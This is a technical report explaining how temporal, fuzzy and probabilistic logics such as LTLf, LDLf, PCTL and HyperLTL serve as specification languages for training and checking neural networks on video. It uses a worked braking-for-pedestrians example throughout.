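# Temporal and probabilistic logics as specification languages for neural networks on video and sequences

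## Sequences, traces and temporal formulas

Temporal logics are formal languages for statements about order in time, and probabilistic logics are formal languages for reasoning with uncertain facts. Researchers in neurosymbolic artificial intelligence, which combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning, use both to write specifications, formal statements of the conditions a network's behaviour must satisfy. An ordinary logical rule, such as "no animal is both a cat and a dog", is often enough for a network that classifies single photographs. A network that processes video, sensor logs or other sequences needs specifications that also cover order, duration and uncertainty.

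Differentiable temporal logics assign numerical values, from which a network can learn, to operators such as "always" and "until", which computer scientists have long used to describe the runs of programs. Probabilistic systems such as DeepProbLog, a logic programming language in which neural networks supply the probabilities of facts, compute the probability that a statement holds. Automata, simple machines that process a sequence one step at a time, connect the two approaches. The temporal logics and the automata both start from a logic of finite sequences in which every formula is either true or false.

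### Why a rule about single frames falls short

For example, a video might show a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The requirement is that whenever a pedestrian is on the crossing, the car brakes then or later. It contains two atomic propositions, or atoms, which are basic statements that are true or false in any one frame. Atom a is "a pedestrian is on the crossing", and atom b is "the car brakes".

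The closest single-frame rule is a → b, which requires the car to brake in every frame with a pedestrian. This is too strict because it rules out a frame in which a pedestrian has stepped out and the driver has not yet reacted, even if the car then stops in good time. Other single-frame rules also fail, because they check each frame on its own and so cannot distinguish a video from the same frames in reverse order. Suppose a two-frame video shows a pedestrian on the crossing and then the car braking. This video meets the requirement, but its reversal does not, because the pedestrian appears only after the braking. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (2026) describes propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not", as offering a static view, which temporal operators extend to cover change.

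### Traces and the perception module

Given a set of atoms P, a trace is a sequence of subsets of P, one per frame, each containing the atoms that are true in that frame. *NeSyA* (Manginas, Paliouras and De Raedt, 2024) uses a driving example with the atoms "tired", "blocked" and "fast", where the subset {tired, blocked} stands for a tired driver on a blocked road in a car that is not going fast. Three atoms allow 2³ = 8 subsets per frame, and in general n frames allow 2^(|P|·n) traces. *T-ILR* (Andreoni, Buliga and colleagues, 2025) used sequences of up to 20 images and up to four atoms, and had to sample the traces because listing them all was impractical.

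A perception module has to produce the trace from the video. This module is a neural network that turns each frame into a number between 0 and 1 for every atom. If exactly one atom can be true in a frame, as with pictures of single digits, the network can end in a softmax function, which makes the numbers add up to one. The driving example needs a separate output for each atom, without that constraint, because a pedestrian can be on the crossing while the car brakes. For sequences with one symbol per step, *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) distinguishes a categorical sequence, which has a definite symbol at each step, from a probabilistic one, which has a distribution over all the symbols at each step.

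### The syntax and semantics of LTLf

Amir Pnueli introduced linear temporal logic (LTL) in 1977 to specify concurrent programs, and its formulas describe infinite traces. Because recorded videos are finite, *LASER* (2023), a system that learns to describe the objects and events in a video, uses LTLf, the version of the logic for finite traces. De Giacomo and Vardi examined LTLf in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (2013). Researchers in planning and business process modelling had already been using it, with little discussion of how it differs from LTL.

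The following grammar generates the formulas of LTLf, where p is any atom:

φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | X φ | φ U φ

X stands for "next" and U for "until". The truth of a formula depends on the frame at which one evaluates it. For frame i of a trace with n frames:

- p is true at i if the trace has p among the true atoms of frame i.
- ¬φ is true at i if φ is false at i, and φ ∧ ψ is true at i if both φ and ψ are.
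- X φ is true at i if there is a next frame (i < n) and φ is true at i + 1.
- φ U ψ is true at i if ψ is true at some frame j, with i ≤ j ≤ n, and φ is true at every frame from i up to, but not including, j.

"Or" (∨) and "implies" (→) have their usual definitions. The temporal operator F φ ("eventually") abbreviates true U φ and means that φ holds now or in some later frame. G φ ("always") abbreviates ¬F¬φ and means that φ holds in every frame from now to the end of the trace. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at frame 1.

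The braking requirement becomes G(a → F b). Suppose that in a five-frame video a pedestrian is on the crossing in frames 1, 3 and 5, and the car brakes in frame 4 only. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the values are:

| Formula | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 | Frame 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| X b | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| F b | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
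| a U b | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| a → F b | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| G(a → F b) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The temporal rows are easiest to fill in from right to left. F b is false in frame 5, where the car does not brake and no frames remain, and true in all earlier frames. a U b has the same values except in frames 1 and 2, where it is false. The car does brake later, but a must hold in every frame until then, and the pedestrian is absent in frame 2. In frame 5 a pedestrian is on the crossing and no braking follows, so a → F b is false there. This makes G(a → F b) false in every frame, so the trace violates the specification.

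If the recording had stopped after frame 4, the same drive would have satisfied it. Cutting long recordings into short clips is likely to produce some violations of this sort, in which the car may have braked just after the cut.

### The last frame

The last frame has no next frame for X to refer to, and LTLf makes X φ false there for every φ, so even "X true" is false. Kogkalidis (2026), in *Backward through Time, Algebraically*, builds the same convention into a software library for evaluating temporal formulas and describes it as deliberately pessimistic about the end of time. The formulas ¬X b and X ¬b are equivalent on infinite traces but not on finite ones, where ¬X b is true in the last frame and X ¬b is false. A more lenient operator, weak next, is true in the last frame whatever formula it is applied to, and agrees with X everywhere else.

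The choice between weak next and the ordinary X can change whether a sequence satisfies a formula. In the driving example of Manginas and colleagues, the rule is that if the driver is tired or the road is blocked, the car should not be going fast at the next time step. Their automaton accepts a sequence that ends before this requirement can be checked, which corresponds to weak next, and it accepts a two-frame input with probability 0.742. Under the ordinary X, a tired driver or a blocked road in the last frame would already violate the rule, and by their figures only about 0.02 of the 0.742 would remain.

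Some familiar formulas also lose their usual meaning on finite traces. On an infinite trace, G F φ means that φ keeps recurring forever. De Giacomo and Vardi show that on a finite trace it means only that φ holds in the last frame, because F φ can be true in that frame only if φ is true there. F G φ means the same thing on a finite trace. The braking formula, G(a → F b), keeps its meaning because an implication separates its G from its F. It still means that every a has a b in the same frame or later. It is also a standard pattern, called "response", in DECLARE, a language for describing business processes. Many of the experiments on neural networks and LTLf use formulas from DECLARE patterns.

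### Four uses of a specification

The same formula can be used at different stages of a network's development and use. During training, it can add to the loss a penalty that grows as the network's outputs get further from satisfying the formula. Andreoni and colleagues note in the T-ILR paper that such constraints typically play no part after training.

The formula can instead form a layer that stays in the model. In T-ILR, this layer changes the network's outputs as little as it can to make the specification true. The later *Time to Reason* (Andreoni, Buliga and colleagues, 2026) uses a layer that computes the degree to which the input satisfies the formula, and takes that value as the model's prediction. Here the formula need not be true of every input, whereas a formula used as a penalty normally should be.

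An engineer can also use the formula to check a recorded sequence. This is straightforward once a trace is available, as the table above illustrates, and most of the difficulty lies in getting the trace right. Finally, an engineer can try to prove that the trained network satisfies the formula. The formula must then hold for every input in some set, most of which nobody has recorded, so this is a much stronger claim than a passed check on one video.

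### Learning what the images show from labels on whole sequences

Each of these uses depends on the atoms having their intended meanings. Symbol grounding is the task of learning which atoms are true in which images. The direct method is to label every frame, which is expensive. *Grounding LTLf Specifications in Image Sequences* (Umili, Capobianco and De Giacomo, 2023) showed that labels on whole sequences can be enough if the formula is known. This set-up has since become the common training task in the field.

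A training example consists of a sequence of unlabelled images and one binary label for the whole sequence, which is 1 if the sequence's true trace satisfies the formula and 0 if it does not. Andreoni and colleagues illustrate the task in *Time to Reason* with a factory in which workers cut, weld, inspect and package, under the rule that no packaging may happen until inspection is complete. Suppose a sequence breaks the rule, but the perception module misinterprets some of the images and the sequence appears to comply. The computed verdict then disagrees with the label, the loss is large, and training pushes the module towards a different interpretation of the images. Whether it reaches the right one depends on how many wrong interpretations the labels rule out.

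The main experiment by Umili and colleagues used handwritten zeros and ones from the MNIST collection, 20 DECLARE patterns as formulas, and sequences of at most four images. Their system classified sequences more accurately than a recurrent network without access to the formula, and it reached high accuracy on single images without any image labels. The averages cover only the best eight of ten runs for each formula, so they overstate the accuracy of both systems.

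For some formulas, no amount of data can determine what each atom means. Umili and colleagues call two atoms indistinguishable if exchanging their values throughout a trace never changes whether the trace satisfies the formula. In their example, brick 0 of a small wall rests on bricks 1 and 2, so the building rule is G(b0 → (b1 ∧ b2)). Bricks 1 and 2 are interchangeable in this rule, so a network that swaps them still agrees with every trace label. A network's accuracy on a balanced set of images is therefore either 100% or 33%, depending on whether it swaps them. The problem can also affect groups of atoms. In the rule for a gate, G(b0 → b2) ∧ G(b1 → b3), exchanging only bricks 0 and 1 changes the rule, but exchanging bricks 2 and 3 as well leaves it the same. The expected accuracy in this case is 100% or 0%.

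The DECLARE pattern F a → ¬F b has the same weakness, since it means only that a and b do not both occur. The braking formula does not, because swapping a and b turns "pedestrian, then braking" into "braking, then pedestrian" and changes the verdict. A high score on sequences therefore does not prove that the grounding is correct. Umili and colleagues found this problem in a Minecraft-like game where an agent must collect a pickaxe and a gem, in either order, before going to a door. The formula treats the two items alike, so confusing them kept accuracy on single images below 100% but did not harm sequence classification.

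Even without such symmetries, one bit per sequence gives little information to learn from. Andreoni and colleagues tested T-ILR on sequences of at most five images of digits, with one atom true in each image. Average accuracy on single images was 100% with two atoms, 72.6% with three and 49.5% with four. They attribute the fall to the exponential growth in the number of possible traces, which makes a single binary label a weaker supervision signal for the grounding. Longer sequences alone did not reduce accuracy in their results, since accuracy with three atoms was 84.6% when sequences could have up to 20 images. The formulas with more atoms were also longer, and each setting used only five formulas, so the experiment does not isolate the number of atoms as the cause.

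### The running example

One small case makes it possible to compare the logics directly. The formula is G(a → F b), the video has three frames, and the perception module has produced these values:

| Atom | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (pedestrian on the crossing) | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| b (car brakes) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The formula and the numbers come from a worked example in *Time to Reason*, where Andreoni and colleagues give a and b no meaning. This report adds the pedestrian and the car for illustration. A pedestrian is probably on the crossing in frame 1, and the car probably brakes in frame 3.

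The true/false semantics does not define a result for such a trace, because none of its clauses covers an atom with the value 0.8. Rounding every number to 0 or 1 would give a result but prevent training by gradient descent, because a small improvement in the perception module would leave the result unchanged. As Kogkalidis explains, the derivative of a rounding step is either zero or infinite, so the loss cannot pass back through it to the network. Fuzzy temporal logics avoid this problem by computing a formula's degree of truth from the degrees of its parts, whereas probabilistic logics keep the formula true or false on each possible trace and add up the probabilities of the traces on which it is true.

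## Which properties need more than first-order logic

LTLf extends propositional logic with operators for time. First-order logic extends it with variables, relations and the quantifiers ∀ ("for all") and ∃ ("there is"), and several well-known systems for training networks on logical constraints start from first-order logic. Over an ordered sequence of frames, the two logics express exactly the same properties, so LTLf is not strictly more expressive than the logic these systems start from. Some requirements on video cannot be expressed in either logic.

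### First-order constraints on a network

A common requirement on a network is that a small change to its input should cause only a small change in its output. Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2023), in *Logic of Differentiable Logics*, write it as follows for a network f, a reference input x̂ and two constants ε and δ:

∀x: ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε → ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ δ

Robustness to perturbed inputs is a first-order property. It requires every input x within distance ε of a given input x̂ to have an output f(x) within distance δ of f(x̂). The formula needs one quantifier over inputs, some arithmetic and an implication.

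Training requires a loss as well as a formula. A differentiable logic consists of a language for constraints and a rule that translates each constraint into a loss. Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019), in *DL2*, build constraints from comparisons between numerical terms, with these main rules:

- L(t ≤ t′) = max(t − t′, 0)
- L(φ ∧ ψ) = L(φ) + L(ψ)
- L(φ ∨ ψ) = L(φ) · L(ψ)

DL2 moves each negation inwards until it reaches a comparison, so that ¬(t ≤ t′) becomes t′ < t, and therefore needs no separate rule for negation. Fischer and colleagues prove that the loss is zero exactly when the constraint is true.

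For example, let ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.2, and take an input at distance 0.04 from x̂ whose output is 0.3 away from f(x̂). DL2 treats "A → B" as "not A, or B" and multiplies the losses of the two parts. The input is 0.06 inside the ε region and the output is 0.1 too far from f(x̂), so the loss is 0.06 × 0.1 = 0.006. The loss would be zero if the input were outside the ε region or the output were within δ of f(x̂).

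The quantifier needs separate treatment because it ranges over the infinitely many inputs within ε of x̂. At each training step, DL2 searches this region for an input that violates the constraint, then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss at that input. The search can miss violations. *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan, 2023) points out that training with a logical loss does not formally guarantee that a property holds in all cases.

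The measured benefit of training with a logical loss varies widely with the constraint. Flinkow and colleagues report results from the original DL2 experiments on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images. One constraint limited how fast the output may change as the input changes, and training raised compliance with it from 5.62% to 99.78%. Resistance to perturbed inputs rose only from 94.5% to 98.36%, because the network was already mostly resistant. In their own test on traffic signs, the network had to give each group of similar signs either a very high or a very low total probability. DL2 raised compliance from 49.97% to 77.25%, while prediction accuracy fell from 89.93% to 88.16%. On a CIFAR-10 constraint, compliance reached only 52.21% with DL2 but 90.74% with the best fuzzy logic. Flinkow and colleagues think the most likely reason is a poorly chosen weight on the logical loss,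 so the gap is weak evidence about the logics themselves.

Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2020), in *Logic Tensor Networks*, take a different approach to quantifiers. Their language, Real Logic, gives every formula a degree of truth between 0 and 1, and neural networks can compute the degrees of its basic statements. A variable stands for a finite list of examples, such as a batch of images, so "for all" only has to combine finitely many values u₁, …, uₙ. The usual formula for this is

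1 − ((1/n) · Σ (1 − uᵢ)^p)^(1/p)

where p is a number of at least 1 that the engineer chooses. At p = 1 the result is the plain average, and as p grows it approaches the minimum. Suppose that a statement has the value 1 in 19 frames of a video and 0 in the twentieth. "For all frames" then has the value 0.95 at p = 1 and about 0.78 at p = 2, whereas the minimum is 0. The setting of p therefore decides how much a single exception matters. *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (2026) applies the same formula to business records, with variables that range over, for instance, all approved loan applications.

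DL2 leaves quantification over infinitely many inputs to its search procedure, and Logic Tensor Networks replace it with a sample, so neither has such a quantifier in its language. Ślusarz and colleagues designed the Logic of Differentiable Logics (LDL) to fill this gap. It is a typed first-order language with numbers, vectors, positions in a vector and functions, including the network. The engineer writes a specification once and then chooses which logic turns it into a loss: DL2, one of several fuzzy logics, or a logic that takes its "and" from work on signal temporal logic but has no temporal operators. A quantifier over the positions of a vector becomes a long conjunction. A quantifier over all real vectors refers to the worst case, although Ślusarz and colleagues used random samples instead in their experiments.

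When "for all" is interpreted as the worst-case loss, logically equivalent formulas can have different losses. In ordinary logic, ∀x(A ∧ B) is equivalent to (∀x A) ∧ (∀x B). Suppose that A has loss 1 on one input and 0 on another, and B has the reverse. With DL2, which adds losses for "and", the first formula has loss 1 and the second has loss 2. Among the logics that Ślusarz and colleagues compare, only Gödel logic, in which "and" is the minimum, always gives both formulas the same value. Rewriting a specification into an equivalent form may therefore change the training objective. Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, have since checked many properties of these logics with Rocq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, and corrected errors in the earlier literature.

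### Kamp's theorem

The case for a stronger logic rests on the premise that first-order formulas cannot express order in time. LDL is enough to refute it. Suppose that a network takes a clip of n frames and returns two vectors, a and b, with one value per frame, and that the engineer supplies a third vector, t, with the times of the frames. The braking requirement is then

∀i: a[i] ≥ 0.5 → ∃j: t[i] ≤ t[j] ∧ b[j] ≥ 0.5

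This formula has no temporal operators. For every frame with a pedestrian, it requires a frame with braking at the same time or later.

Every LTLf formula can be translated into the first-order logic of order, in which variables stand for moments, each atom is a property of a moment, and the only relations are "earlier than" (<) and equality. For example, G(a → F b), evaluated from the first frame, becomes ∀x(a(x) → ∃y(x ≤ y ∧ b(y))). The translation of φ U ψ uses one ∃, for the moment at which ψ is true, and one ∀, for the moments before it. Because every LTLf operator can be defined in first-order logic, LTLf cannot express anything that first-order logic cannot.

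Conversely, every first-order formula with one free variable, which describes a single moment and its surroundings, is equivalent to a temporal formula built from "until" and its mirror image for the past, "since". This direction is much harder to prove. Hans Kamp did so in 1968, and *A Proof of Kamp's theorem* (Rabinovich, 2014) gives a shorter proof. The equivalence holds over the natural numbers, the real numbers and every other Dedekind-complete order (roughly, one without gaps). For finite traces, De Giacomo and Vardi derive from a later result that LTLf has exactly the expressive power of first-order logic even without "since".

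In both results, "first-order logic" means first-order logic that can compare frames only by their order. LDL also has arithmetic, and a first-order formula that uses arithmetic on frame numbers can express some properties that LTLf cannot.

### The practical advantages of temporal operators

In LDL, a vector's length is part of its type, so a specification for a 30-frame video does not apply to a 31-frame one. The temporal formula G(a → F b) has the advantage of applying to traces of any length, though formulas in the first-order logic of order share this advantage.

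Temporal formulas also take little compute to evaluate. F b is true in a frame if b is true there or F b is true in the next frame. A program can therefore work backwards through the video, as in the earlier five-frame table, making one pass for each operator. The first-order version, evaluated as written, may compare every frame with itself and every later frame. With 1,000 frames, that is up to 500,500 pairs, and another nested quantifier can multiply the work by up to 1,000.

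A third advantage is that an engineer can check before training whether any trace satisfies all the rules together. If the rules contradict one another, no network can comply. This check is the satisfiability problem, which is PSPACE-complete for LTLf, as De Giacomo and Vardi explain. An algorithm can therefore solve it using memory polynomial in the length of the formula, though it may still take exponential time.

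The problem is non-elementary for the first-order logic of order, meaning that no fixed stack of exponentials, such as 2^(2^n), bounds the time needed to solve it. De Giacomo and Vardi cite this result for star-free regular expressions, which combine simple patterns by union, concatenation and complement. Each such expression translates into a first-order formula of about the same length, so the lower bound also applies to the first-order logic.

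Kamp's theorem does not solve this problem, because translating a first-order formula into temporal logic can make it enormously longer. Rabinovich notes that for any tower of exponentials of fixed height, some first-order formulas have no temporal equivalent within that size, even on finite sequences. LTLf is efficient partly because some properties with short first-order formulas need very long temporal ones, although the braking rule is short in both logics.

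### Repeating patterns and LDLf

Suppose a camera records 30 frames a second and a radar unit takes 15 readings a second. If b now stands for "a new radar reading has arrived", b should be true in frames 1, 3, 5 and so on, and may be true or false in the others. LTLf cannot express this requirement, and by the equivalence above neither can the first-order logic of order, because neither has a way to keep track of whether a frame's number is odd or even.

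Regular expressions have one. The expression (true; true)* matches any even number of steps, because "true" matches any single step, the semicolon joins two steps, and the star allows any number of repetitions. De Giacomo and Vardi add such expressions to temporal logic and call the result linear dynamic logic on finite traces, or LDLf. It has two new operators:

- ⟨ρ⟩φ is true in a frame if some stretch of the trace that starts there matches ρ and ends in a frame where φ is true.
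- [ρ]φ is true in a frame if every stretch that starts there and matches ρ ends in a frame where φ is true.

The radar requirement is written [(true; true)*]b, which means that b must hold at the end of every stretch with an even number of steps. A stretch of zero steps ends in frame 1, a stretch of two steps in frame 3, and so on. The old operators are special cases, with X b written as ⟨true⟩b and F b as ⟨true*⟩b.

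LDLf can express exactly the properties that regular expressions, finite automata and monadic second-order logic can. Monadic second-order logic extends the first-order logic of order with quantifiers over sets of moments. In that logic, the radar requirement is that there is a set of frames that contains frame 1, contains each later frame exactly when it does not contain the one before, and has b true in every member. LDLf is more expressive than LTLf, but satisfiability is PSPACE-complete for both, and every LTLf formula can be translated into LDLf in linear time.

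An engineer can often stay within LTLf by adding an atom. The number of each frame is known, so a program can supply an atom "odd" without a neural network, and the requirement becomes G(odd → b). LDL can instead use arithmetic to require b[i] ≥ 0.5 whenever t[i] = 2·t[k] − 1 for some k, where t contains the frame numbers. LDLf is most useful when the pattern depends on events in the video, because a program can't then compute the extra atom from the frame number.

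### Recursion

An engineer might require that in the last frame of a video of stacked blocks, the red block rests on the blue one, directly or through any number of other blocks. The perception module can detect direct contact, on(X, Y), and two rules in the logic programming language Prolog define the rest:

- above(X, Y) :- on(X, Y).
- above(X, Y) :- on(X, Z), above(Z, Y).

X is above Y if X is directly on Y, or if X is on some Z that is itself above Y. This definition is recursive. If "on" is the only relation, a first-order formula can define "above" for stacks up to any chosen height, but no single formula works for all heights. Prolog and DeepProbLog both allow recursive definitions, and DeepProbLog also allows uncertainty about which objects are on which.

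"Later than" is the transitive closure of "next frame", just as "above" is the transitive closure of "on", and no first-order formula can define it from "next frame" alone. The first-order logic of order can express G ("always") and F ("eventually") without recursion only because it includes "earlier than" as a basic relation.

Some rules that involve indirect support can still be written in first-order logic. The formula ∀x∀y(on(x, y) ∧ moves(y) → moves(x)) requires everything resting on a moving block, directly or indirectly, to move too. It mentions only direct contact, but it applies again to each block that moves.

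### Proportions of frames

Neither LTLf nor LDLf can express "the car is visible in at least 95% of frames", because no finite automaton can check it. Suppose one could. It has finitely many states, so there must be two positive numbers k < k′ such that it is in the same state after k frames without the car as after k′ frames without the car. If the same 19k frames with the car then follow in each case, the automaton must accept both sequences or reject both. But the car is visible in exactly 95% of the first sequence and less than 95% of the second, so the automaton should accept only the first.

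The difficulty disappears when the clip length is fixed. For clips of 100 frames, an automaton with seven states is enough, since it only has to count the frames without the car up to six. Another option is to replace the global requirement with a local rule that LTLf can express: "After any frame without the car, the next 19 frames show it, or all remaining frames if there are fewer." This rule guarantees 95% for any clip whose length is a multiple of 20. It is stricter than the original requirement because it forbids two frames without the car fewer than 20 frames apart.

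DL2 and Logic Tensor Networks can express a similar requirement on the mean of a network's outputs. DL2 allows any differentiable term in a comparison, so "the mean of the outputs is at least 0.95" is a valid constraint for a fixed number of frames. In Logic Tensor Networks, "for all" with p = 1 computes the same mean. But this mean is not the proportion of frames in which an atom is true. If every output is 0.6 and the threshold for "true" is 0.5, the atom is true in every frame, but the mean is 0.6.

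To check that "the car brakes in at least 95% of the frames with a pedestrian", we need the mean over only the frames with a pedestrian. Averaging the implication pedestrian → brakes over all frames counts each frame without a pedestrian as a full success. If pedestrians appear in 1% of the frames and the car never brakes, that mean is still 0.99. Badreddine and colleagues provide a guarded quantifier, which leaves out the items that fail the condition. In their example, two of three items meet the condition, with values of 0.7 and 0.8. The guarded mean is 0.75, while the mean of the implication is 0.833 because the third item counts as 1.

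### Probability in the answer and in the statement

A trace either satisfies a formula or does not, so "with probability at least 0.95" describes a distribution over traces rather than a single trace. An engineer has to decide which distribution. It can represent the perception module's uncertainty about what the frames of a single video show, or the variation between videos, where the network handles most drives correctly and fails on some. Fischer and colleagues use the second kind in training, where they look for the weights that maximise the probability that the constraint holds for an input drawn from the data.

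Fuzzy logics do not supply such probabilities, even though their values also lie between 0 and 1. Flinkow and colleagues note that fuzzy logics are meant for vagueness, and they point to DeepProbLog as an alternative for reasoning with probabilities. DeepProbLog computes the probability of a query such as "the car brakes after the pedestrian appears". An engineer can then compare that probability with the 0.95 threshold, which is not part of the query.

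Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) puts the threshold inside the formula. Its operator P≥0.95[ψ] is true in a state if the runs that start there satisfy ψ with probability at least 0.95. The result is true or false, so it can form part of a larger formula:

P≥1[G(a → P≥0.95[F b])]

With probability 1, whenever a pedestrian is on the crossing, the car has at least a 95% chance of braking then or later.

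Where the threshold is placed can change whether a car passes. Suppose that a pedestrian steps out in 4% of drives and the car never brakes. The probability of G(a → F b) is then 0.96, because the other 96% of drives satisfy the formula trivially. The car would pass if we computed this probability first and then compared it with 0.95. The PCTL formula, however, is false, because the chance of braking is 0 once a pedestrian is on the crossing.

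The drawback of PCTL is that it needs a model with known transition probabilities, usually a Markov chain, in which the current state determines the probability of each possible next state. A recorded video shows only one run of the system, so to use PCTL an engineer must model how pedestrians and cars behave as well as what the network does.

### Comparing two runs

Robustness to video perturbations relates two runs of the network, one on the original video and one on the altered version. No LTLf formula can express it, because an LTLf formula is evaluated on one trace at a time. For example, suppose all runs must agree on the value of b in the first frame. A system that always makes b true meets this requirement, and so does one that always makes b false, so a formula for the requirement would have to accept the traces of both systems. It would then also accept a system that produces some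 traces of each kind, which violates the requirement.

HyperLTL solves this by adding quantifiers over whole traces to linear temporal logic. With π and π′ as names for two traces, the requirement for a braking detector is

∀π ∀π′: G near(π, π′) → G(b_π ↔ b_π′)

where "near" is true in a frame if the two videos differ by at most ε there. In standard HyperLTL each atom belongs to one trace, so "near" requires an extension with numerical comparisons between traces.

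First-order logic can also compare runs if its variables stand for inputs instead of frames. LDL can treat a clip of 30 greyscale frames with 28 × 28 pixels as one vector of 23,520 numbers, and the formula with ε and δ then applies unchanged. The Lipschitz condition in DL2 has two such variables and requires ‖f(z) − f(z′)‖ < L‖z − z′‖ for any z close to one training input and z′ close to another. HyperLTL adds temporal operators to the comparison, so it can require, for example, that the outputs agree until the first frame in which the videos differ by more than ε. This matters for a network that gives its outputs while the video is still running.

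### Properties of each tracked object

Let a stand for "a pedestrian is on the crossing" and c for "a pedestrian is on the far pavement". Neither atom identifies the pedestrian, so the formula G(a → F c) is too weak to require that everyone who steps onto the crossing later reaches the far pavement. If one person turns back and another crosses afterwards, the formula is true although the first person never arrived.

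First-order temporal logic has variables for objects as well as operators for time, and the requirement becomes

∀x G(on(x) → F across(x))

*First-order Temporal Logic on Finite Traces* (2022) examines the combination of first-order quantifiers and temporal operators for finite sequences. One of its examples is that every reviewer eventually reaches a deadline by which all the submissions they review have been evaluated. If the number of objects is fixed and small, an engineer can give each object its own atoms and write one LTLf formula per object. But the number of pedestrians in a video is seldom fixed, and with either logic the perception module must recognise the same person from frame to frame. If it confuses two people, the formula can be true of the computed trace and false of the video. Satisfiability for first-order temporal logic is also undecidable in general, because the logic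 contains all of first-order logic.

### Requirements and the logics that express them

The table below lists nine requirements on a video network and the weakest of these logics that can express each one. Each entry applies to videos of any length unless it states a restriction.

| Requirement | Weakest logic | Formula or remark |
|---|---|---|
| In a given frame, the car is not both braking and accelerating. | Propositional logic | ¬(b ∧ d), with d for "accelerating" |
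| Whenever a pedestrian is on the crossing, the car brakes then or later. | LTLf, or first-order logic of order | G(a → F b) |
| The car brakes within two seconds. | LTLf at a fixed frame rate | At 25 frames a second, up to 50 nested X operators; signal temporal logic allows bounds in seconds |
| A new radar reading arrives in every second frame. | LDLf | [(true; true)*]b, with b for "new reading" |
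| In the last frame, the red block rests on the blue one, directly or through any number of other blocks. | Logic programs with recursion | DeepProbLog, if the contacts are uncertain |
| The car is visible in at least 95% of frames. | A logic with counting | A finite automaton is enough if the length is fixed |
| Once a pedestrian steps out, the chance of braking is at least 95%. | PCTL | P≥1[G(a → P≥0.95[F b])] |
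| Changing a video by at most ε per frame never changes when the network reports braking. | HyperLTL with numerical comparisons | LDL, if the length is fixed |
| Every pedestrian who steps onto the crossing reaches the far pavement. | First-order temporal logic | LTLf, if the number of pedestrians is fixed |

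## Fuzzy truth values for temporal formulas

Fuzzy temporal logics compute a formula's degree of truth by replacing "and", "or" and "not" with arithmetic on numbers between 0 and 1. Andreoni and colleagues define three versions of fuzzy LTLf that differ only in which arithmetic operations they use. The versions give different truth values for the same video and, more importantly for training, very different gradients.

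### The Gödel, Product and Łukasiewicz connectives

A t-norm, written ⊗, is a function used for "and". It must be commutative, associative and non-decreasing, and 1 ⊗ x must equal x. Each t-norm has a corresponding t-conorm, written ⊕, which is used for "or" and follows from De Morgan's law: x ⊕ y = 1 − ((1 − x) ⊗ (1 − y)). In all three versions, "not x" is 1 − x, and "x implies y" is (1 − x) ⊕ y.

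| Semantics | x ⊗ y | x ⊕ y | x → y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | min(x, y) | max(x, y) | max(1 − x, y) |
| Product | x · y | x + y − x · y | 1 − x + x · y |
| Łukasiewicz | max(x + y − 1, 0) | min(x + y, 1) | min(1 − x + y, 1) |

For example, let x = 0.8 and y = 0.7. Under Gödel, "x and y" is 0.7, the smaller of the two values. Under Product it is 0.56, the probability that two independent events both occur. Under Łukasiewicz it is 0.5, because the shortfalls of 0.2 and 0.3 add up. The values of "x or y" are 0.8, 0.94 and 1 respectively. If every input is 0 or 1, all three give the same results as ordinary logic, so they can differ only on frames where the perception module is uncertain.

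### The backward recursion for until

Let v(φ, i) be the value of φ in frame i. The value of X φ in frame i is v(φ, i + 1), or 0 in the last frame. For "until", Andreoni and colleagues use a recursion:

v(φ U ψ, i) = v(ψ, i) ⊕ (v(φ, i) ⊗ v(φ U ψ, i + 1))

φ U ψ holds now if ψ holds now, or if φ holds now and φ U ψ holds in the next frame. A program computes the value of φ U ψ by starting at the last frame and working backwards, with the value after the last frame set to 0.

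In the running example, a = (0.8, 0.1, 0.2) and b = (0.1, 0.3, 0.7), so a U b has the value 0.7 in frame 3. Under Gödel, frame 2 gives max(0.3, min(0.1, 0.7)) = 0.3, and frame 1 gives max(0.1, min(0.8, 0.3)) = 0.3. The likely braking in frame 3 does not affect this result, because a pedestrian is probably absent in frame 2. The same steps give 0.351 for frame 1 under Product and 0.2 under Łukasiewicz.

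F φ is still true U φ, and its recursion unrolls into a repeated "or" from frame i to the last frame n. Likewise, G φ becomes a repeated "and":

- v(F φ, i) = v(φ, i) ⊕ v(φ, i + 1) ⊕ … ⊕ v(φ, n)
- v(G φ, i) = v(φ, i) ⊗ v(φ, i + 1) ⊗ … ⊗ v(φ, n)

### The running example under each semantics

The formula G(a → F b) takes three steps: F b, then the implication in each frame, then G.

| Semantics | Formula | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 |
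|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | F b | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| | a → F b | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| | G(a → F b) | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Product | F b | 0.811 | 0.79 | 0.7 |
| | a → F b | 0.849 | 0.979 | 0.94 |
| | G(a → F b) | 0.781 | 0.920 | 0.94 |
| Łukasiewicz | F b | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| | a → F b | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| | G(a → F b) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The value of the whole formula is its value in frame 1, so the video satisfies the requirement to degree 0.7 under Gödel, 0.781 under Product and 1.0 under Łukasiewicz. The Łukasiewicz result is surprisingly high, since the module does not assign full certainty to any frame. Łukasiewicz "or" adds values, so a 0.3 chance of braking in frame 2 and a 0.7 chance in frame 3 make "eventually" completely true.

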